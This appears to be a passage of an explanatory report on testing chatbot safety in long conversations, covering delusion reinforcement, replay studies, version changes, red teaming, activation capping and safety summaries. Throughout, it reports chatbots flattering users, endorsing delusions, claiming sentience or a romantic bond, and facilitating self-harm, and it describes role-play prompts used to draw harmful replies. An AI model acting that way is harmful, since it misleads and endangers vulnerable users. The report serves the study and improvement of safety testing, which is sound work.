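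Even the app tests began without stored memories, because the researchers used new accounts and temporary chats to keep one conversation from affecting the next. They suspect that memory helps reinforce delusions but could not test this. The 20-turn conversations were also short compared with those that led to lawsuits, and the two human graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.52 for overall harmful and protective scores).

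### The same model name two months later

The original Spiral-Bench tests of GPT-5 date from mid-August 2025, and Kirgis and colleagues repeated them in early October. Both teams used the API, and the comparison covers the same 14 opening messages. GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful as protective behavior in August, but the proportions were reversed in October.

A language model graded both sets of replies. The human graders scored only the October conversations and found a smaller imbalance, with about 2.6 times as much protective as harmful behavior. But GPT-4o's results stayed about the same between the two dates, so it was probably GPT-5 that changed, not the test.

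An OpenAI update is the likely reason. The model name used in the test, "gpt-5-chat-latest", pointed to whichever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT was using at the time. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3 to respond better to people in distress. On a set of difficult conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, the share of replies that complied with OpenAI's rules rose from 27.3% for the August version to 92.6%. On conversations about emotional dependence on ChatGPT, it rose from 50.7% to 97.6%. The exact dates of the October tests are not public, so some may have preceded the update.

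If a user had a disturbing conversation in August and asked a researcher to check it in October, the researcher would thus have tested a much safer model under the same name. The researcher would have found nothing, but the user's report could still have been accurate. An update can also make a model worse after a clean test.

A safety test of a dated version is still valid for that version after the product changes, and it gives later testers something to compare with. Kirgis and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that safety testing is "practically for naught" if the product can change the next day. But a result without a date and an exact version loses most of its value after an update.

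### Why GPT-4o behaved better when researchers replayed old chats

Replaying a conversation supplies the history that a fresh session lacks, but it may still not reproduce the original behavior. In DelusionEval, Moore and colleagues gave GPT-4o excerpts from real harmful chats, most of which were originally with GPT-4o. The new replies were much less harmful than the old ones.

| Behavior | Original replies | GPT-4o in the replay |
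|---|---|---|
| Delusional, such as endorsing a delusion | 86.2% | 50.3% |
| Sycophantic | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| Romantic or other claims of a bond | 67.0% | 36.0% |
| Facilitates harm | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| Discourages self-harm | 28.0% | 30.0% |
| Discourages violence | 19.1% | 7.2% |

Moore and colleagues write that the gap is expected because they selected harmful excerpts. They also suggest that the replay lacked parts of the original setup, such as ChatGPT's system prompt, memories from other conversations or the exact version of the model. If so, their test may underestimate the danger in real use.

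#### The effect of choosing bad excerpts

Choosing the worst excerpts produces a gap between the original results and a rerun, even if the model and its input are identical. Suppose GPT-4o endorses a delusion in exactly half of its replies, at random. About one in 18 ten-reply excerpts will contain at least eight endorsements. If researchers keep only these excerpts, the average endorsement rate in them will be 82%. When they run the same model again, the average falls to 50%, because the new replies weren't selected for endorsing the delusion.

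Moore and colleagues selected strongly for frequent behavior, starting with the tenth of excerpts in which a behavior was most frequent and going further down the list only for rare behaviors. In the full logs, according to their earlier study, the chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21.2% of their messages. The rate was 81.1% in the selected excerpts and 45.4% in GPT-4o's replay. Different models labeled the logs and the excerpts, so the percentages aren't exactly comparable, but the replay rate falls between the typical rate and the selected one, as expected.

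The results for discouraging violence fit this explanation too. For this behavior, the researchers selected excerpts in which the original chatbot had done the right thing unusually often. If selection explains the difference, the replay should look worse, and it did (7.2%, against 19.1% in the original chats). The rates for discouraging self-harm hardly differed. However, only 20 excerpts dealt with discouraging violence, and ChatGPT's own safety layers could also have helped in the original chats.

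#### The effect of missing context

The replays also left out everything before the excerpt, which could be hundreds of messages. The researchers preferred excerpts that made sense on their own, which limits the effect of the missing context. In their test of longer histories, 100 more messages raised the share of GPT-5.4's replies that were delusional by about 4 percentage points. At that rate, closing the 36-point gap would take about 900 messages, though GPT-4o may well be more sensitive to added history than GPT-5.4.

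Memory could have contributed more. In the experiment at Meta, a matching user profile raised inappropriate agreement by 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o. But nobody knows what the 18 users' accounts had stored, or whether the product used that information in these chats.

The app's other layers are a less convincing explanation, because GPT-4o behaved better in the app than through the API in the comparison by Kirgis and colleagues. If the same was true in the original chats, removing those layers should have made the model behave worse in the replay. But the app may have been less protective at the time of those chats.

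The model versions behind the original replies are also uncertain. The replay used the GPT-4o version from November 2024, and OpenAI changed GPT-4o several times in the following months. Only 64% of the original replies definitely came from some version of GPT-4o, and for 26% the model is unknown.

Selection probably explains much of the gap, since the researchers built it into their test, but the contribution of missing context is unknown. Splitting each excerpt could separate the two effects. Researchers would select excerpts using only the odd-numbered chatbot replies, then compare the original and new versions of the even-numbered ones. If the gap mostly disappeared, selection would be the main cause. Any remaining gap would point to missing context or a different model version. Until someone does this, the 36-point gap should not count as a measure of what memory adds.

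### Single-prompt testing and the Raine complaint

The Raines, who are suing OpenAI over their son's suicide, allege in their *First Amended Complaint* that the company evaluated GPT-4o's safety "almost entirely through isolated, one-off prompts". They base this on the GPT-5 system card, in which OpenAI reported that model's safety tests. GPT-4o had scored 100% on single prompts asking for self-harm instructions, but it scored 73.5% when OpenAI tested it on conversations with several rounds, as it did GPT-5.

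The Raines contrast this with their son's use of ChatGPT, alleging that he and the chatbot eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day. That is about 325 replies a day, more than twice the total in all 50 tests of the invented example.

If the allegation refers to all safety testing, OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) contradicts it. OpenAI had more than 100 outside red teamers, who try to provoke bad behavior from a model before or around its release. They worked in four phases, and only the first was limited to single-turn conversations.

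| Phase | Red teamers | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | Single-turn |
| 2 | 30 | Single-turn and multi-turn |
| 3 | 65 | Multi-turn |
| 4 | 65 | Multi-turn, in the iPhone app |

GPT-4o's red teamers covered self-harm, among other subjects, but they concentrated on the model's new voice features. OpenAI doesn't say how many turns their conversations had, and a conversation with only two turns counts as multi-turn. The red teaming continued until late June 2024, so part of it came too late to affect GPT-4o's launch on May 13.

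The Raines' argument about the 100% score is stronger. If the score came only from single prompts, it could not show how GPT-4o would respond after a long conversation about suicide. A perfect score could easily have given a false sense of security, whatever the red teamers found.

GPT-4o's drop to 73.5%, however, reflects harder cases as well as longer conversations. The score appears to come from Production Benchmarks, a test set that OpenAI says it made deliberately difficult and built around cases in which its existing models did not yet respond ideally. The August version of GPT-5 scored only 80.5% on self-harm instructions in this set. To separate the effect of harder cases from that of longer conversations, OpenAI could send the last message of each conversation by itself and compare the results.

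OpenAI's later tests are closer to the reported cases. In its system card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI says its tests are typically "very long conversations" that already contain bad replies from earlier models. The tests check whether the new model can recover from a conversation that has gone wrong. Before releasing GPT-5.3 Instant, OpenAI added simulated users who hold extended conversations about mental health, emotional dependence and self-harm.

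A ten-minute check can miss failures, while these tests can make them look more common than they are. OpenAI deliberately chooses difficult cases and warns that the error rates don't represent average use, so a 10% failure rate doesn't mean that one in ten distressed users gets a harmful reply. To estimate how common problems are in actual use, the company also measures them in live conversations, which outsiders can't do.

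### A fault that appeared only after an hour's break

Companies with full access to their own product can also fail to reproduce a real fault. In early 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that it had gotten worse. Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, according to *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026).

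Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* later traced the complaints to three changes the company had made. One affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. When the user came back, the software was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once, to save time, but a bug made it do so again on every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive.

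The bug could not appear in a fresh session or in a long one without a break, and it did not affect the API. Anthropic's staff did not notice it at first in their own work or in the company's tests, partly because an unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning hid it in most sessions. The company took more than a week to find the cause.

Another of the three changes was a system prompt sentence that limited the length of replies. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Anthropic found a 3% drop in one test only when it used a broader set of tests and removed lines of the prompt one at a time.

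These faults were in a programming tool and were unrelated to delusions, but they are a well-documented case in which users were right and the developer's tests found no problem.

### What an empty result rules out

Fifty clean tests are still useful to a company about to release an update. They show that the chatbot, in that version and with those settings, does not routinely give harmful answers to anyone who asks these questions in a new chat. If 10% of replies to the tester's questions were harmful, the chance of 150 clean ones would be less than one in a million.

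The result leaves open whether:

- the failure is rare even in new chats;
- it depends on a long history, stored memories or custom instructions;
- a user who has changed over several weeks would phrase the message differently and get a different answer;
- the app behaves differently from the API;
- an earlier or later version of the model has the problem.

A harmful reply in a short test is much more informative than a clean result. It proves that the model can fail without any history, so nobody needs to reconstruct weeks of conversation to see the problem.

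### Records needed for a fair reproduction

To give a report a fair test, the tester needs as much of the original input as possible.

| Record | Who can usually supply it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Full log with dates, including edited messages and replaced replies | User | An excerpt may leave out the message that changed the conversation, or a request to play a role |
| Memory contents at the time | User in part, company in full | The product may have revised or deleted them since |
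| Custom instructions at the time | User | They may have asked for the behavior |
| Exact model version and any switch between models | Company | The same name can refer to a different model later |
| Settings, such as app or API, personalization, reasoning level and temperature | User and company | They can change the reply even if all the text is the same |
| System prompt, filters and any cuts to the history | Company | The model may have received something quite different from the chat on the user's screen |

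Users should save these records before they delete the conversation or turn off memory. Even a careful user can't get all of them. ChatGPT's memory summary, for example, is incomplete.

Companies don't automatically see every conversation either. After an earlier decline in Claude's quality, Anthropic said its privacy rules limit when engineers may look at conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback. Willison (2025) quotes the company as saying that this kept engineers from examining the interactions they needed to reproduce the bugs. Because the rules protect users, the practical solution is for affected users to submit the conversations themselves.

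With these records, the tester can replay the conversation up to the disputed reply and generate the next one many times (say, 150). They can then remove one part of the input at a time, such as the memories, the instructions or the first half of the log, to see which parts affect the reply. If a record is missing, the tester should state what they used instead. For example, a replay without the memories that finds no misbehavior is little evidence about a user whose account was full of them.

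### Reports that nobody can reproduce

Reports that testers can't reproduce can also be misleading. A user may have asked the chatbot to play a prophet two hours before the alarming reply, or may remember a vague answer as a clear instruction. Screenshots can be incomplete or fake.

Bayes' rule shows how much a tester should change their mind after finding nothing. In the invented example, suppose the tester initially gives the report a 50% chance of being true. If it is false and the chatbot never gives such replies, the 50 short tests will certainly find nothing. If it is true, they will still find nothing 86% of the time. Finding nothing therefore changes the odds that the report is true from 1 to 0.86, which lowers its probability only from 50% to 46%.

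Now suppose the tester has the full records and replays the conversation from a point where 2% of replies would be harmful if the report is true. If it is true, the chance of getting 150 clean replies is 4.8%. If all 150 are clean, the probability that the report is true falls from 50% to about 5%. Clean replies in a fair reproduction can therefore be strong evidence against a report, unlike clean replies in a short test. No test could refute the claim that the failure happens only when nobody is checking.

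If the records no longer exist, the tester often cannot settle the question. The company can still look for similar complaints, as Anthropic eventually did, and check whether they share a version, a date or a setting. Many independent reports of the same unusual fault are better evidence than one, although press coverage can lead people to describe their experiences in similar words.

A genuine log shows what the chatbot wrote, but the user may still be wrong about why. The Claude Code users were right that the product had become worse. In the idle-session bug, the model was the same but the software around it was deleting its earlier reasoning, so anyone who blamed a new model would have been wrong.

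## Safeguards built for long conversations

Companies have tried to make long conversations safer by limiting their length, changing the model, and carrying warning signs over from one chat to the next. They have also started building safety tests from conversations that went wrong. Most figures on whether these measures work come from the companies themselves, and independent tests mostly use conversations of 20 turns or fewer.

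### Turn limits and break reminders

Microsoft opened a preview of its Bing chatbot in early 2023. In sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive and give unhelpful replies, according to Search Engine Journal. That February, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* announced a limit of five turns per session and 50 per day, on the grounds that very long sessions can "confuse the underlying chat model". After the fifth turn, users had to start a new topic with an empty history. Within days Microsoft raised the limits to six and 60, as Comeau (2023) reported in *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions*.

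A six-turn limit prevents failures that take 100 turns to develop within one chat, but not those that develop quickly. In Salmani and Lewis's experiment, most of the decline came by the sixth reply. A turn limit also has no effect on stored memories, custom instructions or text that a user pastes into the next chat. Some delusional spirals in real chat logs continued across many short chats.

Microsoft published no comparison of replies before and after the change, but it reported that most users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. Few people searching the web would therefore have missed the longest sessions. Losing them would be a much bigger problem today, when people spend hours with a chatbot on a program or a thesis chapter and need it to use what they wrote at the start.

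Break reminders are a less intrusive safeguard. Since August 2025, ChatGPT has shown a pop-up in long sessions that reads, "is this a good time for a break?" Users can close it by clicking "Keep chatting". OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) presents the reminders as a way to keep users in control of their time. OpenAI gave no figures on how many users take a break, how long they stop, or whether it helps them.

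A break reminder doesn't change the model's input, so someone who returns to the same chat in the morning continues with the same history. The break could still help if the person sleeps, since lack of sleep can contribute to mania. OpenAI could measure this by showing the reminders to a random half of users and comparing how the two groups' conversations develop over the following weeks.

If a model could end a chat itself, most people would not have to face a fixed limit. But the model would make that decision with the same long history in its input, and a model that has agreed with a delusion for 200 turns is unlikely to end the conversation because of that delusion. A chat that suddenly closes could also feel like another rejection to a suicidal user.

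### OpenAI's October 2025 update

OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025, after more than 170 clinicians had written sample replies, rated answers or advised the company. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company's latest models "maintained over 95% reliability in longer conversations".

OpenAI ran this test itself, using a new set of long conversations that it built from real-world scenarios and selected because models were likely to fail on them. In these conversations, users asked for instructions for suicide or self-harm. OpenAI did not publish the number of conversations, their length or its definition of reliability.

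A user's risk depends on what the 95% figure measures. If it is the share of whole conversations without a bad reply, a user has a 5% chance of getting one in a conversation like these. If it is the share of single replies that are good, and each reply fails independently, a user who asks 20 times has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one bad reply.

The system card addendum for the same update has no table on long conversations. OpenAI reported a rise from 80.5% to 89.0% on its regular set of difficult cases about self-harm instructions. The model is unlikely to be safer in long conversations than in the regular set, so the two sets probably differ in difficulty or scoring. The 95% for long conversations can't be compared with scores from other tests.

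Clinicians also compared the new model's answers with GPT-4o's and found 52% fewer undesired answers on suicide and self-harm, 39% fewer on other serious mental health problems and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. Each comparison covered 507 to 677 items, and the clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time. Their ratings usefully supplement the automated scores, because OpenAI used the same written guides to train the model and to define a good answer.

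The addendum also suggests that ordinary users may get slightly less accurate answers. On a test of short factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the rate of made-up answers rose from 49% to 52%. OpenAI didn't say whether the safety training caused this.

ChatGPT also began to pass some sensitive conversations to reasoning models. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) cited the company's finding that these models follow safety rules more consistently. In DelusionEval, a test built from real harmful chats, Moore and colleagues found little benefit from reasoning alone. Setting GPT-5.4 to high reasoning lowered the rate of delusional replies by 2.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 5.5-point fall to a 0.4-point rise. Qwen3.5 sometimes used its reasoning to justify a bad reply, concluding that it shouldn't claim to be sentient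 in a scientific sense but was "alive" within the story through the user's love. Passing a conversation to a different model could still help if that model is safer for other reasons.

#### What independent tests found in later models

DelusionEval supports OpenAI's claim of progress. Delusional replies fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o to 15.6% with GPT-5.4, and claims of a romantic or other bond fell from 36.0% to 11.1%. But the older GPT-4 Turbo gave delusional replies in 32.3% of cases, so part of the improvement reversed an earlier decline. GPT-5.4 still got worse with longer histories. OpenAI and Google helped fund the study, so it is not entirely independent.

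The research organization Transluce published a much larger test in August 2026, with more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users in crisis and 77 model versions from about eight developers. Recent models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Transluce found almost no cases in which the newer models endorsed or facilitated suicide.

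With special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Transluce also compared chatbot apps with the API. The apps showed banners pointing to sources of help but were otherwise not generally safer. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the models themselves, at least in conversations of this length. The conversations contained just over a million messages in total, an average of about 20 messages or ten turns each, so the results are little evidence of how the models behave at turn 200.

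The remaining failures often involved a practical task, such as help with a farewell note or a story that seemed to be about the user's own suicide. The company Mpathic found a similar weakness in tests using 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns, designed by fifty clinicians. Models handled explicit suicide risk better than less obvious cases, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026).

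Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, found that chatbots missed "breadcrumbs", signs of a crisis spread over several messages. In a normal chat, the model receives the earlier messages again at every turn, so the nonprofit was wrong to attribute this partly to chatbots processing each message independently. But a model can receive a warning sign and still give it too little weight.

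### Activation capping

Retraining changes what a model tends to do, while activation capping intervenes as it writes. Lu and colleagues developed the method to keep a model near the assistant end of the Assistant Axis. At each token, the software applies this formula:

new h = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's current activation, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the cap, which despite its name is the lowest permitted position on the axis. Suppose τ is 10. If h is at position 12, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If h is at 7, the minimum is −3, so the software adds 3v and moves h back to 10.

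Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of positions in 912,000 sample replies, some from the normal assistant and some from models playing other characters. This was roughly the assistant's average position. They had to apply the cap in several of the network's layers at once, such as 8 of the 64 in Qwen 3 32B.

The researchers then tested capping on 1,100 prompts that told a model to play a harmful character and asked it a harmful question. Without capping, the models gave harmful replies to between 65.3% and 88.5% of these prompts. Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60%, which would still leave a rate of roughly 26% to 35%. It did not lower overall scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the best settings using the same kinds of tests they reported, so the results may be somewhat better than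 they would be on new prompts.

These prompts were short. The evidence for long conversations is a few case studies in which the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping on. In one, a simulated user had grown attached to Llama 3.3 70B and wanted to leave the world behind. The uncapped model endorsed this, while the capped model recognized serious distress and suggested contact with other people. Nobody has published a test of capping over several hundred turns.

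Capping is most likely to harm role play and fiction, because requests for an unusual voice move a model away from the assistant character. Capped Qwen still accepted a role but steered unethical requests toward legal alternatives. The four capability tests did not measure whether it could still write a convincing villain.

A cap set in English can also affect ordinary replies in other languages. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted a separate axis for each of 31 languages in Qwen3-32B and compared its direction with that of the English axis. On a scale where 1 means an identical direction, similarity ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Two separate extractions in English had a similarity of 0.969.

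In all 30 other languages, the model's normal state fell below the English limit. Capping would therefore change the model's activations even when it was behaving normally, most of all in languages with little text on the web. Yoo and colleagues measured where the normal state fell in each language, but not how much capping would affect the quality of replies. A company could set a separate limit for each language, but it would first need reliable samples of normal and role-played replies in each one.

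### Asking the model to assess the user first

A developer without access to a model's activations can instead ask the model to assess the user before it replies. Aquilina and colleagues tried this with four open-weight models that had often failed in the team's simulated conversations with delusional users. In one version, the model first rated the user's distress, and the software put the rating into the system prompt for the reply.

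For users who were distressed but not delusional, this multiplied the odds of a more harmful reply by 0.36. For delusional users, a further factor of 2.69 brought the combined multiplier to about 0.97, so the benefit almost disappeared. Recognizing the distress did not stop the models from following the logic of the delusion.

Only one version significantly reduced how strongly the models confirmed delusions. In that version, the model first judged whether the user was delusional and then wrote a recommendation for how to respond. But this judgment was unreliable. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly labeled 62% of the turns from distressed users without delusions as delusional, and OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional turns. With Llama, many sad or anxious people would get replies meant for someone with psychosis.

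The simulated users reacted to each reply, so the results reflect both the instructions and the different paths the conversations took in each version. Aquilina and colleagues did not use these methods to improve Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5, which already had close to the best possible safety scores.

### Safety summaries across chats

The measures described so far can't help if the warning sign is in a different chat. In the earlier example, a user wrote about being a burden and later asked who would take a cat at short notice. If the user had asked about the cat in a new chat, even a very careful model would probably have recommended an animal shelter.

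The safety summaries that OpenAI introduced in May 2026 are meant for such cases. A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short, factual note when a conversation contains signs of suicide, self-harm or possible harm to others. ChatGPT keeps the note for a limited time and uses it only if relevant to a serious safety concern in a later chat. ChatGPT may then ask how the user is doing, refuse to give dangerous details or suggest support. Mental health professionals advised OpenAI on when to create a note, how much earlier conversation to consider and how long to consider it.

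The same update included new training to recognize risk that builds up within one conversation. OpenAI reported gains for both situations but not the rates of safe replies before and after. A 50% gain could mean a rise from 20% to 30%, which would leave most replies unsafe, or from 60% to 90%.

If the share of safe replies rose by half, it was at most two-thirds before the increase, because 1.5 times the old share can't exceed 100%.

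| OpenAI's test | Reported gain in safe replies | Highest possible starting rate |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm, one long conversation | 50% | 66.7% |
| Harm to others, one long conversation | 16% | 86.2% |
| Suicide and self-harm, several conversations | 39% | 71.9% |
| Harm to others, several conversations | 52% | 65.8% |

If OpenAI meant percentage points, the starting rates must have been even lower. Either way, before the update, at least a third of replies in the long conversations about suicide and self-harm were not the intended safe ones. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had reported over 95% reliability in long conversations. The tests differ, and the newer one focuses on ambiguous requests whose meaning depends on earlier messages. A model can apparently refuse open requests for suicide instructions very reliably and still miss the meaning of an ambiguous request, such as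 a question about a cat.

The 50% and 16% gains are for single conversations, so they don't show how much the notes contribute. The tests with several conversations are more informative, but OpenAI did not separate the effect of the notes from that of the new training. Running the updated model with and without the notes would separate the two.

OpenAI also had the notes graded in more than 4,000 evaluations, where they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy average could mean that many notes contained a small inaccuracy or that a few were badly wrong. At the extreme, about one note in six could have received a 1, the lowest score, and the rest a 5.

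A summary can also make a reply worse. When Aquilina and colleagues had models summarize the conversation before each reply, the odds that the model directed the user toward help fell to 0.61 times the baseline. The researchers suspect that the summaries reinforced the delusion by repeating it. OpenAI's notes have a narrower purpose and come from a specially trained model, but they would have the same weakness if they recorded a user's belief without noting that it was doubtful.

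### False alarms and privacy

Few conversations involve an emergency, so even a good detector produces many false alarms. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is 1,500 people in a million. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a detector finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

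- correct flags: 1,500 × 0.90 = 1,350
- false flags: 998,500 × 0.01 = 9,985

Only about 12% of the flagged users would be at risk. OpenAI writes that it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases.

A false alarm can do more harm when it affects later conversations. Anthropic's app shows a banner with helplines when a classifier detects possible suicidal thoughts, including in fiction, and a novelist who sees it can ignore it. But a note stored by ChatGPT could make it more cautious with the same novelist in a later chat about medication or bridges. OpenAI limits this risk by using notes only for serious concerns, and its testers had no meaningful preference between everyday replies with and without them. That overall result may not reflect the experience of the small group of people who write about suicide or deal with it in their work.

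The parental controls that OpenAI announced in September 2025 can alert parents when ChatGPT detects that a teenager whose account is linked to theirs is in acute distress. An alert may save a life, but a false alarm could reveal a private conversation about a friend or a school essay.

People may also object to the storage itself. Someone might turn off memory because they don't want a company to keep a record of a crisis, yet safety summaries still apply. In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't say how long it keeps these summaries or whether users can read or correct them. There is a good argument against letting users turn them off, since a person planning suicide might be the first to do so. But people who know that ChatGPT may keep such summaries might also stop confiding in it, which would leave it with fewer warning signs to detect. By default, Claude's memory leaves out sensitive subjects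 such as health, which protects privacy better but gives Claude less context in later chats.

### Tests built from conversations that went wrong

In December 2025, Anthropic published test results for several Claude models on conversations about suicide and self-harm, and on sycophancy. In the hardest tests, newer models continued real conversations that users had shared through the app's feedback button. Many of the earlier replies in those conversations came from older models that had handled the situation less well.

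| Share of appropriate replies | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message with clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Scenarios with several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Continuing real conversations | 36% | 73% | 91% |

Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 looked almost equally safe on single messages but were 55 percentage points apart when they had to continue a troubled conversation. The tests contain different cases, so conversation length alone doesn't explain the differences between rows.

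Anthropic did not say how long the conversations were. People who press a feedback button also aren't typical users. Anthropic ran the tests without Claude's system prompt, which includes guidance on sensitive subjects, so the app might do better.

The results for sycophancy were much worse. Given older conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic, Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic had not selected these conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed little correction. In live conversations with a simulated user, however, the same three models scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and encouragement of delusions. A model that seldom starts flattering a user may therefore still continue if the conversation is already full of flattery.

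Anthropic attributes the low scores to a trade-off with warmth. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, which users could find excessive. Similarly, Aquilina and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 were about equally safe with delusional users, but that Haiku was more dismissive of their feelings (0.71 versus 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 2). Human and automated ratings of dismissiveness agreed only weakly, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

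Companies can also turn failures from their own use into tests. In July 2026, OpenAI described a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Limited use inside the company exposed failures that its existing tests had missed, and OpenAI also found that the model forgot instructions, as described earlier. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It said that improvements on these tests led to safer behavior in actual use, but it published no numbers.

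OpenAI then replayed some of the earlier situations with new safeguards. It acknowledged in a footnote that a replay won't always repeat the original failure, because of chance and because OpenAI can't reconstruct the situation perfectly. A replay without the failure is therefore hard to interpret. If a failure recurs in only 40% of replays without the new safeguards, for example, it would be absent from 60% of replays even if the safeguards did nothing. A fair test would replay each situation equally often with and without the safeguards and compare the failure rates.

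Simulated users who react to each reply avoid some of these problems, and by autumn 2026 they had become a regular part of OpenAI's testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from October, include mental health tests with adversarial simulated users, as well as MentalHealthBench, which more than 80 licensed experts helped develop. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) explains that the benchmark covers everyday problems as well as emergencies, so it can also help detect whether a safer model has become less useful to people who are merely stressed.

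Transluce has already released its simulated users and scoring rules, and it plans to release its testing tools by the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). Outside researchers could then run similar tests at greater length, continuing the same conversations for several hundred turns.
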